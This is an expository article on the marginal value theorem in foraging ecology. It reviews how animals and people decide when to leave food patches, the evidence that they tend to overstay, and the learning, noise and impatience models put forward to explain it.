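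A high rate of gain is poor evidence that a forager times its departures well. A forager that ignores travel time and always stays 86 steps still achieves over 96 per cent of the best rate in all three environments. It loses 3.6 per cent when the travel time is 20 steps and 2.4 per cent when it is 100. *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory* gives a similar case for patches of two sizes, where a forager that used the large-patch rule in small patches as well would lose only about 1 per cent of the best rate.

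A test should therefore report both residence times, which show whether the forager responds to its environment as the theorem predicts, and the rate of gain, which shows how much its errors matter. Garcia, Gupta and Wikenheiser (2023) calculated both in *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats*. Their rats alternated between two patches, so a policy consisted of two residence times. The researchers ran 500 simulations of every pair of residence times from 0 to 600 seconds, in one-second steps. The resulting map shows how far a rat's choice is from the best pair and how many food pellets the rat loses as a result.

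### Travel time and the food left behind

The theorem's best-known prediction is that foragers stay longer when patches are further apart. In the drawing, a longer journey moves the starting point of the line to the left, so the line touches the gain function further along. This argument covers only identical patches, and it fails if travel uses energy as well as time, because the net gain from a patch then changes with the distance. Calcagno and colleagues proved that the prediction still holds when patches differ and when travel uses energy, except in unusual cases such as the patch that yields steadily and then stops, where the forager should stay for 86 steps however long the journey.

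Because the prediction is so general, confirming it provides little evidence for the theorem in particular. Stephens cites an argument by the biologist John McNamara that any model of rate maximisation would predict the same trend, however the forager decides to leave. A forager can also follow the trend and still stay much too long every time, as many animals do.

The *giving-up density* is the amount of food left in a patch when the forager leaves. The theorem requires the rate of gain at departure to be the same in every type of patch the forager uses. If that rate depends only on how much food is left, the giving-up density should also be the same in every patch, however much food was there at the start. Longer journeys lower it, as the last column of the table shows.

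Suppose half the patches in the example hold 6,000 units instead of 3,000, the forager still takes 1 per cent of the remaining food per step, and travel takes 50 steps. R* is then 20 units per step, and the forager should leave each patch when about 2,000 units remain. It therefore takes about 1,000 units from an ordinary patch and 4,000 from a rich one, four times as much from a patch that started with twice the food.

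### When better patches call for shorter stays

Calcagno and colleagues found that the theorem does not generally predict longer stays in better patches, though many biologists have read it that way. They counted any change that raises R* as an improvement and examined how the best residence times respond. Whether a forager should stay longer depends on how the patches are better and on the rest of the habitat.

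Every improvement raises R*, which gives the forager a reason to leave all patches sooner. It may also make the gain function steeper in the improved patches, which is a reason to stay longer in those. The next table shows both effects when some patches in the example hold twice as much food and travel takes 50 steps.

| Share of patches that are rich | Best long-run rate | Best stay in an ordinary patch | Best stay in a rich patch |
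|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 12.7 | 86 | 155 |
| Half | 20.0 | 41 | 110 |
| Almost all | 25.4 | 16 | 86 |

The best stay in a single rich patch in an ordinary habitat is 155 steps. If every patch is rich, the best stay is 86 steps, the same as when every patch is ordinary, because the higher return available elsewhere exactly offsets the benefit of staying longer in a rich patch. Earlier theorists had noticed this cancellation for particular gain functions, and Calcagno and colleagues proved it for any gain function multiplied by a constant. They also showed that it fails when patches differ, unless all of them improve in the same proportion. With an even mixture of rich and ordinary patches, the average stay is 75 steps, shorter than in either uniform habitat.

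Pyke's prediction that foragers should spend less time per patch when average patch quality rises is therefore not general either. It fails when all patches double in value, since the best stay does not change. But improving one type of patch does shorten the best stay in every other type that the forager uses, as the middle column of the table shows for the ordinary patches. Making good patches more common also shortens the best stay in the good patches themselves.

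Improving patches can shorten the best stay in them. Suppose that every patch in the example gave 500 units on arrival, before the usual yield began. This bonus raises R* without making the gain function steeper afterwards, so the best stay falls from 86 steps to 58.

Even within one habitat, where R* is the same for all patches, the forager should sometimes spend less time in the better type of patch. For example, two types might each hold 3,000 units, but the forager takes 1 per cent of what is left per step in slow patches and 2 per cent in fast ones, so the fast ones are better. If the types are equally common and travel takes about 16 steps, R* is 24, and the forager should stay 22 steps in a slow patch and 46 in a fast one. If travel takes about 125 steps, R* drops to 10, and the forager should stay 110 steps in a slow patch but 90 in a fast one, because by then the fast patch has only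 about 500 units left.

For gain functions of this shape, according to Calcagno and colleagues, a forager should stay longer in faster patches if it depletes every patch by less than about 63 per cent, and longer in slower patches if it depletes every patch by more than that. A biologist who saw an animal stay longer in slower patches could easily mistake behaviour the theorem predicts for evidence against it.

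In the same example, the theorem predicts different giving-up densities for slow and fast patches. When R* is 10 units per step, the forager should leave the slow patch when 1,000 units remain and the fast one when 500 remain, because each patch then yields 10 units per step. Unequal giving-up densities are therefore evidence against the theorem only if the same amount of food is equally easy to gather in both patches.

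## How closely animals and people follow the predicted leaving times

An experimenter who knows the gain function and the travel time can calculate when a forager should leave. In 1977 Richard Cowie published a test of this prediction with great tits in an aviary, where artificial trees held several patches that all started out equally good. Cowie varied the time and effort the birds needed to move between patches. Because one gain function applied to all the patches, solving the theorem's equation for each travel time gave a curve of predicted residence times. The birds stayed longer when travel took longer, and according to Schlender and colleagues their average times fitted the curve. Individual stays varied a good deal, however, and Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, notes that more of them were too long than too short.

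Alejandro Kacelnik's 1984 field experiment used starlings that were feeding young. The parents learned to collect mealworms from a dispenser that released them at longer and longer intervals during each visit (Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues, 1990, *Starlings exploiting patches*). Kacelnik therefore controlled the gain function, and he changed the travel time by moving the dispenser nearer to the nest or further away. From these, the theorem predicts how many mealworms a parent should collect before it flies home. The average load rose with distance, and Cuthill and colleagues consider the prediction accurate.

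Nonacs nevertheless counts this experiment as a case of overstaying because, by the ordinary theorem, the starlings stayed too long more often than they left too early. The best account of their behaviour, however, assumed that they maximised the energy available for their chicks' growth. Whether a visit counts as too long therefore depends on which currency the birds are assumed to maximise.

### Nonacs's survey

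Both experiments are among the 33 studies that Nonacs collected. The animals matched the theorem's quantitative prediction in only three of them. In 19 they usually stayed too long, in two they usually left too early, and in two they made both errors about equally often. In the other seven, the animals could not have matched the prediction either, but Nonacs could not tell in which direction they had erred. Tree sparrows, for example, spent the same average time in patches of five different qualities, which cannot be right for all five.

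Chance is a poor explanation for this pattern. If each of the 21 studies with a clear direction had been equally likely to err either way, the probability of 19 or more showing overstaying would be about 1 in 9,000. Nonacs concluded that the theorem leaves out something fundamental, then simulated foragers that must also avoid starvation and predators. These foragers generally do best by staying longer than the theorem predicts.

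The survey is better evidence of how often animals overstay than of how much. Nonacs classed each study by its authors' view of the general trend, and did not check their assumptions or calculations. One study of guinea pigs is classed as showing overstaying, although the animals met the prediction in 12 trials and stayed too long in only six. Horned lizards that were close to the prediction on average are in the same class as bluegill sunfish that stayed between 4 and 157 per cent too long. A mistake that many experimenters share could also make animals appear to overstay. If experimenters often underestimate travel time, for instance, they will predict stays that are too short.

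### Rats, gerbils and people

Later experiments control the patches more precisely. Gancarz, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task*, gave 1,794 thirsty rats a choice of two water spouts. The first drink at a spout was 150 microlitres, and each further drink, at least four seconds later, was 20 per cent smaller. When a rat switched spouts, the one it had left refilled. To represent travel time, the rat had to wait 0, 6, 12, 18 or 24 seconds after switching before it could drink again.

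With a delay of 6 seconds, a rat that takes one drink per visit gets 150 microlitres in 6 seconds, or 25 microlitres a second. Two drinks give 270 microlitres in 10 seconds, or 27 a second, and three give 366 in 14 seconds, or 26.1 a second. To maximise its rate, the rat should leave after two drinks. With a delay of 24 seconds, it should leave after five.

The rats stayed longer when the delay was longer, but they adjusted too little. They overstayed at delays of 0 and 6 seconds, came close to the optimum at 12, and left too early at longer delays. Some of the overstaying may come from the calculation, which includes the programmed delay but not the time a rat needs to cross from one spout to the other. Adding that time would lengthen the optimal stay, but it would also make the early departures at long delays look earlier, so it cannot explain both errors.

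Rats overstayed more consistently in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019). Eight rats pressed a lever for sugar water, receiving 8 microlitres less with each press, and could poke their noses into a port to move to a fresh patch. When the travel time rose from 10 to 30 seconds, the rats made about 1.9 more harvests per patch. They also stayed longer in patches that started with more. Both changes are in the direction the theorem predicts, but the rats made about 3.4 more harvests per patch than it predicts on average, and this excess did not differ significantly between the two travel times.

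In a second experiment, the first harvest from every patch gave 90 microlitres, and each later harvest gave either 8 or 16 microlitres less than the one before, depending on the patch. Each harvest took 12 seconds, as did travelling between patches, so the best policy was to leave the slowly depleting patches after four harvests and the others after three. The rats left the fast-depleting patches sooner, as they should, but overstayed by about two harvests on average. In the slowly depleting patches, staying two harvests too long lowers the long-run rate by about 4 per cent. In a third experiment, where the best number was again four, the rats overstayed by more than four harvests on average. Staying four harvests too long lowers the rate by about 12 per cent.

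People vary more. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, Güldener, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2024) paid people to find targets among distractors on a screen, and let gerbils collect food from two spouts. In both tasks, rewards rapidly became harder to get as the forager stayed longer. The researchers estimated the rate of gain at departure from the time since the last reward, so a person who left after 10 seconds without a find counted as gaining one item per 10 seconds. They then split the people into two halves by how long each person searched without success before giving up.

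The more persistent half gave up after 10.4 seconds on average. By then their estimated rate of gain was well below their whole-task average of 0.165 items a second, so they had overstayed. The other half gave up after 4.1 seconds, left the poor and medium patches at about the right time, and left the best ones too early. The gerbils left when their rate was at or above the average, so they did not overstay either.

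The contrast between the two halves comes partly from how Güldener and colleagues divided people, because the waiting time they used to do so also determines the estimated rate at departure. Still, people who stayed longer did earn less over the whole session. The difference between the species is harder to interpret, since the people searched a screen for money and the gerbils ran around for food. *Ageing is associated with exaggerated overstaying in foraging behaviour* reports another experiment with people, in which most participants overstayed and older adults did so more than younger ones.

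People who gather food for themselves may follow the predicted leaving times more closely. *Nahua mushroom gatherers use area-restricted search strategies* (Pacheco-Cobos, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2019) tracked experienced mushroom gatherers among the Nahua, an Indigenous people of Mexico, by GPS and recorded where they found mushrooms. The researchers had no map of the patches, so they fitted a model to the gatherers' step lengths and turns to infer when each gatherer was searching within a patch and when they had moved on to look for another. The gatherers switched after a predictable time, in agreement with the theorem. This is valuable evidence from outside the laboratory, but it is less direct than an experiment because the researchers inferred the patches from the same movements whose timing they were testing.

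### Noisy decisions

No forager leaves at exactly the right moment every time. In the earlier worked example, leaving too early reduced the intake rate more than leaving too late by the same amount, so a forager with poor timing might do best to aim to leave late. Cash-Padgett and Hayden have proposed that animals overstay for this reason. *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations* also mentions this explanation, and another in which the forager is still learning what its patches hold.

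Leaving times are noisy. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, reanalysed two experiments in which people collected virtual milk or berries, as well as the travel-time experiment of Kane and colleagues. All three groups overstayed. Even when the same forager returned to the same type of patch in the same environment, the standard deviation of its leaving time was typically 20 to 50 per cent of the mean. This spread was about as large late in the task as early on, so practice did not remove it. Scholey and colleagues reproduced it with a rule in which the forager's chance of leaving at each moment rises as the patch's yield falls.

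However, noise of this size justifies very little overstaying. In the worked example with a travel time of 50 steps, the best stay without noise is 86 steps. If the forager's departures scatter around its target with a standard deviation of 26 steps, which is 30 per cent of that stay, it should aim for 92 steps. If the scatter grows in proportion to the target, it should aim for about 84, because a later target also makes its timing worse. In the two experiments with people, the scatter was about the same however long the average stay was, which favours the compensation account. But six extra steps are far too few to explain rats harvesting twice as often as they should.

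Adler and Kotar (1999), in *Departure time versus departure rate*, studied an extreme case, the "blundering forager". The idea came from nematode worms that seemed to leave their food only by wandering off and failing to find the way back. A blundering forager is equally likely to leave at every moment, however depleted the patch is, and can adjust only how likely that is. If a patch depletes at rate *a* and travel takes time *t*, the best average stay is the square root of *t*/*a*. In the worked example, *a* is 0.01 per step and *t* is 50 steps, so the best average stay is 71 steps, compared with 86 for a forager with perfect timing.

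A blundering forager should overstay only if *a* × *t* is greater than 3.215, which in this patch means journeys of more than 321 steps. For the bluegill sunfish in Nonacs's survey, *a* × *t* was about 0.1, so the model predicts that they leave early, but they overstayed. Adler and Kotar do not consider this a fair test, because sunfish catch their prey one at a time and probably do not leave patches by getting lost.

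The model also shows why a correct average stay is weak evidence of good foraging. The blundering forager does worst, relative to one with perfect timing, when their average stays are equal. It then gains only 77 per cent as much, yet an experimenter who looked only at averages would think its timing was perfect.

### Distorted time perception

Foragers might also leave at the wrong time because they misjudge how much time has passed. Pigeons behave as if they had an internal clock that runs faster when food comes faster. With such a clock, a minute of rich feeding would seem longer than a minute of waiting, so a forager might underestimate a good patch and leave too soon.

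Hills and Adler (2002), in *Time’s crooked arrow*, showed that this need not happen. Suppose that perceived time is *b* times the real time plus *s* times the amount of food eaten. A forager with a real long-run rate of R then perceives a rate of

R / (*b* + *s*R)

This expression rises whenever R rises, so the residence time that maximises the perceived rate also maximises the real one, and a forager that misjudges time in this way still leaves at the right moment.

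This result holds only if the clock's basic speed is the same during travel as in a patch when no food is coming in. If travel speeds up the clock, journeys seem longer than they are and the forager stays too long, whereas a clock slowed by travel makes it leave too early. The forager also leaves too early if the basic speeds are equal but the clock takes time to respond to food. To explain overstaying, Hills and Adler had to assume that travel speeds up the clock, for which they had only indirect evidence, from honeybees.

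Kane and colleagues tested a different distortion, in which rats underestimate the wait after each reward. If rats do this, they should overstay more when the wait is longer. In an experiment with eight other rats, the researchers increased the wait from 3 to 12 seconds. The rats left earlier, as the theorem predicts when harvesting is slower, and did not overstay significantly more than before.

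### Impatience

A forager that values delayed rewards less than immediate ones will tend to overstay, for the same reason as an artificial agent with a discount factor. The timing of a delay should also matter to an impatient forager, even if the long-run rate stays the same. Kane and colleagues tested this by moving three seconds of waiting from after each reward to before it, while keeping the time per harvest at 15 seconds. Under the theorem, this should not change when the rats leave, but they left about 2.3 harvests earlier when the wait came before the reward. The researchers also doubled every reward and every delay, which does not change the best number of harvests, and the rats stayed about 1.9 harvests longer. A simple reluctance to leave a patch cannot explain either result. A model in which a reward's value grows less than proportionally with its size might explain the second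 result, but not the first.

Of the models that Kane and colleagues compared, one that combined a steep discount rate with a shallow one fitted best. Models with distorted time perception also predicted the general pattern but fitted less well, so the experiments favour impatience as the explanation without ruling out the others.

The much larger experiment by Gancarz and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If rats overstay because they must wait a long time for the next patch, they should not overstay when there is no wait. But the rats in this experiment deviated most from the best length of stay when the delay was 0 seconds, and they left too early at the longest delays, where impatience should matter most.

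It is also unclear whether a forager's impatience carries over from one task to another. *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task* compares four rhesus monkeys' behaviour in a patch task and in a standard test, where they chose between rewards after different delays. The monkeys were very impatient in the standard test but much more patient when foraging, and day-to-day changes in one measure were unrelated to changes in the other. Kane and colleagues found a closer connection in their rats. For three of eight animals, discount rates estimated from foraging predicted choices in the standard test better than rates estimated from the test itself. For all eight, however, rates from the test predicted foraging less well than rates from foraging did.

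Impatience would also have to change within a session to explain how the rats behaved in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*. The optimal stay was 89 seconds when travel was short and 147 seconds when it was long. The rats' first visits were about right or too short, but later visits grew longer and in some conditions reached nearly twice the optimum. A constant amount of noise does not predict this drift either, but tiredness or fading hunger might.

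### Adjusting in the right direction

An experiment by Cuthill and colleagues suggests that an animal can respond correctly to travel time and still miss the best leaving time. Before each visit to a feeder, six starlings had to fly back and forth between two perches either five or 60 times, with the number chosen at random. At the feeder, each reward required more hops than the last. Since one journey gave no information about the next, the best policy was to take the same amount of food on every visit, based on the average journey. Instead, the birds took more after a long journey than after a short one, and earlier journeys had no effect.

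When all journeys in a session are the same length, as they were in Kacelnik's experiment, the latest journey is as long as the average one, so this habit does not lower the bird's rate of food intake. A bird that responds only to its latest journey will stay longer in each patch when patches are further apart, as the theorem predicts, without keeping track of any average.

Six other starlings had patches that gave five rewards at a steady rate and then nothing. These birds took the same number of rewards after long and short journeys, which is the best policy. It is much easier to notice that a patch has stopped yielding than to judge when a slowly falling yield has reached the long-run average.

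*Foraging as an ethological framework for neuroscience* (Grima, Haberkern and colleagues, 2025) cites field and laboratory studies of many species whose behaviour agrees with the theorem's predictions. Animals and people usually stay longer when travel takes longer, but they seldom leave at the exact time predicted. Only three of the 33 studies in Nonacs's survey found that they did.

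## Foragers that must learn what their environment holds

The leaving times that these experimenters calculated are right for a forager that already knows what its patch still holds and how quickly it could find food elsewhere. A bird new to an area knows neither. In *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior*, Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009) treat these as separate problems. A forager can judge its current patch from what it finds there and how long it waits between finds. Estimating R*, the best attainable long-run rate, takes experience of many patches and of the journeys between them. A bird that has spent years in one orchard may know R* well but not know whether the tree it has just landed in has any fruit.

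### A patch that may be empty

Suppose that half of all patches hold one item, the other half are empty, and the two kinds look the same. In a patch with an item, the forager takes 10 seconds on average to find it, and the chance of finding it in the next second is the same however long the forager has already searched. Travel between patches takes 20 seconds.

The forager's recent rate of finds is a poor guide to when it should leave here. If it finds the item after two seconds, it has been gaining half an item per second, much more than it can expect anywhere else. But the patch is now certainly empty, so the forager should leave at once. If it has found nothing after two seconds, its rate so far is zero, yet it should stay.

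What matters is the probability that the patch still holds an item. Imagine 100 such patches, 50 of them empty. After 10 seconds of search, the forager will have found the item in about 32 of the full patches. That leaves 68 patches without a find, of which 18 hold an item, so the probability is 18/68, or about 27 per cent. For a search of t seconds without a find, Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, yields

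p(t) = 0.5 × exp(−t/10) / (0.5 × exp(−t/10) + 0.5) = 1 / (1 + exp(t/10))

The probability p(t) that the patch holds an item falls from 50 per cent on arrival to 12 per cent after 20 seconds of unsuccessful search. If an item is there, the forager finds it at a rate of one per 10 seconds, so the expected rate of gain is p(t)/10 per second. The forager should leave when this rate falls to R*.

To find R*, consider a forager that leaves after a find and otherwise gives up after G seconds. It gains 0.5 × (1 − exp(−G/10)) items per patch on average. It spends G seconds in each empty patch and an average of 10 × (1 − exp(−G/10)) seconds in each full one, so the long-run rate is

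R = 0.5 × (1 − exp(−G/10)) / (20 + 0.5 × G + 5 × (1 − exp(−G/10)))

The rate is highest when G is about 19 seconds, which gives an R* of 0.0126 items per second, or one item every 79 seconds. At that point p is 12.6 per cent, so p/10 equals R*, as it should. A forager that follows this rule leaves about one in seven full patches without finding the item. No forager with the same information could do better, although an observer who knew what was in the patches might count these departures as mistakes.

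A forager that could recognise empty patches on arrival and skip them would gain 0.02 items per second, 59 per cent more than the best rule yields without that information. A forager that ignored its finds and stayed equally long in every patch would do best with 15 seconds per patch, but would still gain 12 per cent less than one that followed the best rule. The marginal value theorem also gives 15 seconds when applied to the average gain function of all the patches. Using expected gains makes the mathematics smooth, but averaging over patches in advance discards whatever the forager learns during its visit.

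### When a find should lengthen a stay

When a patch can hold more than one item, finding one leaves one fewer to find, but it also suggests that the patch may have been rich to begin with. Which of these matters more depends on how the items are distributed among the patches. Oaten published a general model of foraging in patches with uncertain contents in 1977, and Green, McNamara and Iwasa were among those who worked on the problem over the following decade.

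In the fishing game in Hutchinson, Wilke and Todd (2008), *Patch leaving in humans*, each pond starts with 9.7 fish on average, and each remaining fish has about a 0.5 per cent chance of surfacing each second. In one version, every pond starts with 9 or 10 fish. In another, the fish are scattered over the ponds at random, so the numbers follow a Poisson distribution. In a third, they are clumped, with a variance 4.4 times as large, so there are more very rich and very poor ponds. The table shows how many fish a well-informed angler should expect to remain after 60 seconds of fishing, not counting time spent landing fish.

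| Fish caught in 60 seconds | Even ponds | Random ponds | Clumped ponds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 10.5 |

In even ponds the angler knows roughly how many fish there were at the start, so each catch means one fewer is left. The best policy is to leave after a fixed number of catches, about four in this game, however long they take. In clumped ponds each catch suggests a rich pond, so it should lengthen the stay. In random ponds each catch leaves one fewer fish but also suggests that the pond started with more. These two effects cancel exactly, so the angler should leave after a fixed time, whatever the catch.

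In all three cases, an angler who knows how fish are distributed among ponds needs only the number caught and the time spent fishing. The time since the last catch adds no further information.

In the example with a single item, the expected rate of gain keeps falling until the forager leaves, so it can leave as soon as that rate reaches R*. In a clumped pond, however, the next catch could reveal that the pond is rich. The angler should stay a little past the point where the expected rate falls to R*, because it can still leave if no fish comes.

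### How people decide when to leave a pond

Hutchinson and colleagues had 100 people play this game for 45 minutes and paid them for each fish. Each person saw only one kind of environment and had to learn from experience how the fish were distributed. Travel between ponds took 25 seconds, except in a fourth version with clumped ponds, where it took 15 seconds. The next table leaves out the first 15 minutes, when people were still getting used to the game. The average stays are geometric means, which give less weight to a few very long stays.

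| Environment | Best average stay (seconds) | Observed average stay (seconds) | Share of best possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 100 | 168 | 84% |
| Random | 103 | 183 | 86% |
| Clumped | 65 | 207 | 73% |
| Clumped, shorter journeys | 47 | 170 | 72% |

Of the 100 people, 96 stayed too long on average. Each extra fish was associated with a stay about 19 seconds longer, with no significant difference between environments, although in even ponds a catch should have led people to leave sooner. Nobody left after a fixed number of fish, even though this was the simplest policy and practically the best one in even ponds.

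People were more likely to leave the longer they had waited since the last catch, the longer they had waited before that catch, and the longer they had been at the pond. Such a rule makes stays longer where fish come quickly. Most people also said they relied on the current wait. The screen displayed the number of fish caught at the current pond, but this number did not help predict when people left once the analysis included the timing of catches.

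Relying on the current wait is a reasonable strategy. A forager that leaves after a fixed time without a catch, called a *giving-up time*, can earn between 88 and 97 per cent of the best possible rate in these four environments. This rule is also fairly safe when the forager has misjudged its surroundings. The best giving-up time for even ponds still earns 97 per cent of the maximum in clumped ones, while the best policy for even ponds earns only 41 per cent there. People mainly went wrong by waiting too long, and they did worse than they could have with a well-chosen giving-up time.

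People's habit of leaving just after a catch is harder to defend. A fifth of departures came within four seconds of one, usually after a long wait. Hutchinson and colleagues suspect that these people had promised themselves to stay for one more fish so as not to waste the time they had already spent, although that time was lost whether they stayed or left.

Uncertainty about the environment may account for some of the overstaying. People's tendency to leave rose during the last 30 minutes, as expected if they were still learning. Fear that the game might end during a journey cannot explain the overstaying, because people would have had to expect the game to end in well under a minute. Hutchinson and colleagues also calculated that an angler who cares only about how soon the next fish comes would stay between 133 and 188 seconds on average, which is much closer to what people did. They consider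 this match only suggestive, because it may be a coincidence and earlier experiments with people had favoured rate maximisation.

### Learning the average rate

A forager that can judge its patch perfectly still needs something to compare it with. The simplest way to estimate R* is to keep a running average of experience:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × latest experience

The weight w is a number between zero and one. With a small w the forager changes its estimate slowly and remembers the distant past, while with w equal to one it remembers only the latest experience.

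A forager can use its own average rate as a standard in a stable environment, even though leaving at the wrong time makes that average lower than R*, because the error corrects itself. In the worked example with a travel time of 50 steps, R* is 12.7 units per step. A forager that believes the average to be 9 stays for 120 steps, until its yield falls to 9, but earns an average of 12.3. If it adopts 12.3 as its new estimate, it stays for 89 steps and earns 12.7. A forager that starts with too high an estimate leaves too early, earns less than it expected and lowers its standard. A modeller can calculate R* by the same process of guessing and checking.

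In *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task* (2015), Constantino and Daw tested whether people learn in this way. Players chose between harvesting apples from a tree that yielded fewer each time and spending time travelling to a fresh one. Their model predicts the next harvest from the last one and the rate at which trees deplete. It compares this prediction with what the player could expect to gain elsewhere in the same time, which is the estimated average rate multiplied by the time a harvest takes. Suppose that a tree has just given 6 apples, each harvest is 88 per cent of the one before and a harvest takes three seconds. If the player estimates the average rate at 1.5 apples per second, three seconds are worth 4.5 apples. The next two harvests should yield about 5.3 and 4.6, so the player should take both. The third should yield only about 4.1, so the player should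 leave before taking it.

Constantino and Daw compared this model with *temporal-difference learning*, a standard method in reinforcement learning and the leading theory of incremental learning in neuroscience. A temporal-difference learner has no separate estimate of the average rate. It learns a value for each choice in each situation, such as harvesting from a tree that last gave 6 apples, by comparing its prediction with the reward it received and the value of the next situation. When journeys become longer, a temporal-difference learner has to revise the values of many situations, whereas a forager that tracks the average has to change only one number, which applies to every tree.

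In two experiments, Constantino and Daw varied the opportunity cost of time between blocks of the game. The version reused in *PET-measured human dopamine synthesis capacity and receptor availability predict trading rewards* had journeys of 6 or 12 seconds and trees whose yield fell by 6 or 12 per cent per harvest. Constantino and Daw's players adjusted to such changes, and the average-rate model explained their individual choices better than temporal-difference learning did. This is good evidence that people track something like the opportunity cost of time. Such tracking does not explain why they overstay, because a forager that has learned the average rate correctly and compares it with the next harvest leaves at the right time.

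Mice seem to learn about their environment too. Webb and colleagues varied both the travel time and the rate of depletion, sometimes at random. The mice's residence times were consistent with the marginal value theorem, assuming they used Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about the environment.

### Why the last journey should not matter

The starlings that Cuthill and colleagues studied took about 0.8 more rewards after a journey of 60 flights than after one of five, although the order of the journeys was random. A forager that knows the average journey length should ignore the journey it has just made. That time is already gone and doesn't affect the length of the next journey, so it changes neither the yield of the patch nor the value of leaving.

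This remains true even if long journeys come in runs, as long as the length of the journey changes only from one trip to the next. After a long journey the bird may expect another, but it has to make that journey sooner or later, and staying in the patch only postpones it. The bird should respond to recent journeys if travel times change as time passes, whether or not it travels. A headwind, for example, may slow every flight for an hour, and a bird that stays longer in each patch while the wind blows makes fewer slow flights.

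Cuthill and colleagues considered several reasons why their starlings responded to the last journey when it was uninformative. A full crop does not explain the response, because if the birds were filling up to the same level each time, a large meal should have led to a smaller one, but large meals tended to follow large meals. Frequent interruptions could make the near future matter more, but this would justify the birds' behaviour only if they also expected long journeys to come in runs. Starlings may have evolved to expect travel conditions to persist, or they may just rely heavily on their latest experience.

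The birds may not have relied entirely on the last journey. Their meals differed less between long and short journeys than the theorem predicts for a bird that treats the last journey as typical. Averaging the last journey with older ones could produce this pattern. The older journeys' influence would have been hard to detect, because they would have been a nearly constant mixture of long and short.

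The mistake also lowers the forager's long-run rate only slightly. Suppose that journeys in the worked example take 20 or 100 steps at random. The best policy is to stay 93 steps every time. A forager that treats the last journey as typical stays 57 steps after a short journey and 115 after a long one, but its long-run rate is only about 3 per cent lower. Cuthill and colleagues calculated that, across environments that change at very different speeds, responding partly to the last journey does better overall than always using the average. Responding in this way may therefore be sensible for a bird that does not know how quickly its environment changes.

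### When learning is worth the trouble

The *value of information* is the difference it makes to a forager's success. Information that would not change the forager's behaviour has no value, however accurate it is. Eliassen and colleagues used this idea to ask when natural selection should favour learning about the environment. They simulated a foraging season of 4,000 time steps and compared foragers that learned when to leave a patch with foragers that had inherited the best fixed giving-up time. Learning had drawbacks, since a forager that moved on to sample more patches spent more time travelling and might abandon a good patch.

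Research has found that a forager's estimates of its environment are most reliable when food comes steadily, patches are alike and nothing changes over time, but an inherited rule does nearly as well in those conditions. Learning is most useful when the environment becomes richer or poorer during the season or when patches differ, although both make accurate learning harder.

The same tension affects how much weight a forager should give recent experience. A short memory is useful when conditions are changing and each patch gives accurate information about the environment. When patches differ widely, a forager with a short memory mistakes one poor patch for a poor environment, so it does better to update slowly.

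Foragers sometimes do better if they use no information at all. When food came in rare, large items, foragers that judged a patch by how long they waited for a find did worse than foragers that ignored their finds and stayed for a fixed time. Waits between rare items vary so much that a forager relying on them often leaves good patches. Eliassen and colleagues give the example of an arctic fox that finds a dead reindeer and learns very little about where to find another.

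### Can rational inference explain overstaying?

A forager that keeps one running average ignores the differences between types of patch. In *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning* (2023), Harhen and Bornstein argue that people try to learn what types there are, and overstay because they are uncertain about them. They had presented the model and an experiment in a conference report, *Humans adapt their foraging strategies and computations to environment complexity* (2022).

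In the model, a forager sorts patches into types by how quickly they deplete, without knowing in advance how many types exist. Before it learns anything about a new patch, it expects an old type in proportion to how many patches of that type it has already met, and leaves some probability for a new type. If N is the number of earlier patches of a given type and n is the number of all earlier patches, then

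probability of that type = N / (n + α)

probability of a new type = α / (n + α)

A larger α makes the forager more likely to think that a patch is of a new type. If α is 1 and the forager has met six patches of one type and three of another, it gives the next patch a 60 per cent probability of being the first type, 30 per cent of being the second and 10 per cent of being a new type. It revises these probabilities as it sees the patch deplete, and uses them to predict its next harvest.

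As in Constantino and Daw's model, the forager compares this prediction with the value of leaving, which is the average rate multiplied by the time a harvest takes. However, it first discounts the value of leaving, more heavily when it is less certain what type of patch it is in. An uncertain forager therefore undervalues leaving and stays too long. As it learns the types, it should overstay less.

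The experiment was a game in which people dug for gems on planets of three types. In a later version, each dig yielded on average 80, 50 or 20 per cent as much as the one before, depending on the type. Each new planet had an 80 per cent chance of being the same type as the last. Nobody told the players that planets differed. Someone who treated all planets alike would expect yields to halve with each dig. After getting 80 gems on a rich planet, they would expect 40 from the next dig, when the average was 64, and might leave too early. After getting 20 gems on a poor planet, they would expect 10 instead of 4, and might stay too long.

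Several results fit the model. The 116 people in the analysis overstayed on average, but less in the last two blocks of the game than in the first two. They overstayed on poor and middling planets, but not significantly on rich ones. They were slower to make their first choice when a planet differed in type from the one before, which suggests that they noticed the types. The model also predicted how long people stayed more accurately than average-rate learning or temporal-difference learning did, on planets held out from fitting.

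This is decent evidence that people distinguish types of patch and that learning reduces overstaying. The evidence that overstaying is rational is weaker. A forager can use Bayes' rule to infer the types, but the rule does not imply that it should undervalue leaving when it is unsure. Harhen and Bornstein justify the discounting with theoretical work showing that an agent with an inaccurate model of its environment can do better by planning less far ahead. Showing that their players' discounting was rational would require evidence that it raised their earnings, not just that a model with discounting fits their choices better. The researchers also excluded 82 of the 198 people they recruited, some for unusually long or short stays, which makes it harder to say how common the pattern is.

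In a follow-up study, *Structure Inference in Complex Environments Improves From Childhood to Adulthood* (Harhen, Budiono and colleagues, 2026), 252 people aged 8 to 25 played the same game. Younger players tended to treat all planets as one type and left sooner than adults, while players of all ages responded to uncertainty. Working out the types brought little reward in this game, because the researchers had arranged the planets so that foragers who assumed one type would earn about as much as those who distinguished several. This arrangement was useful for measuring how people see the environment.

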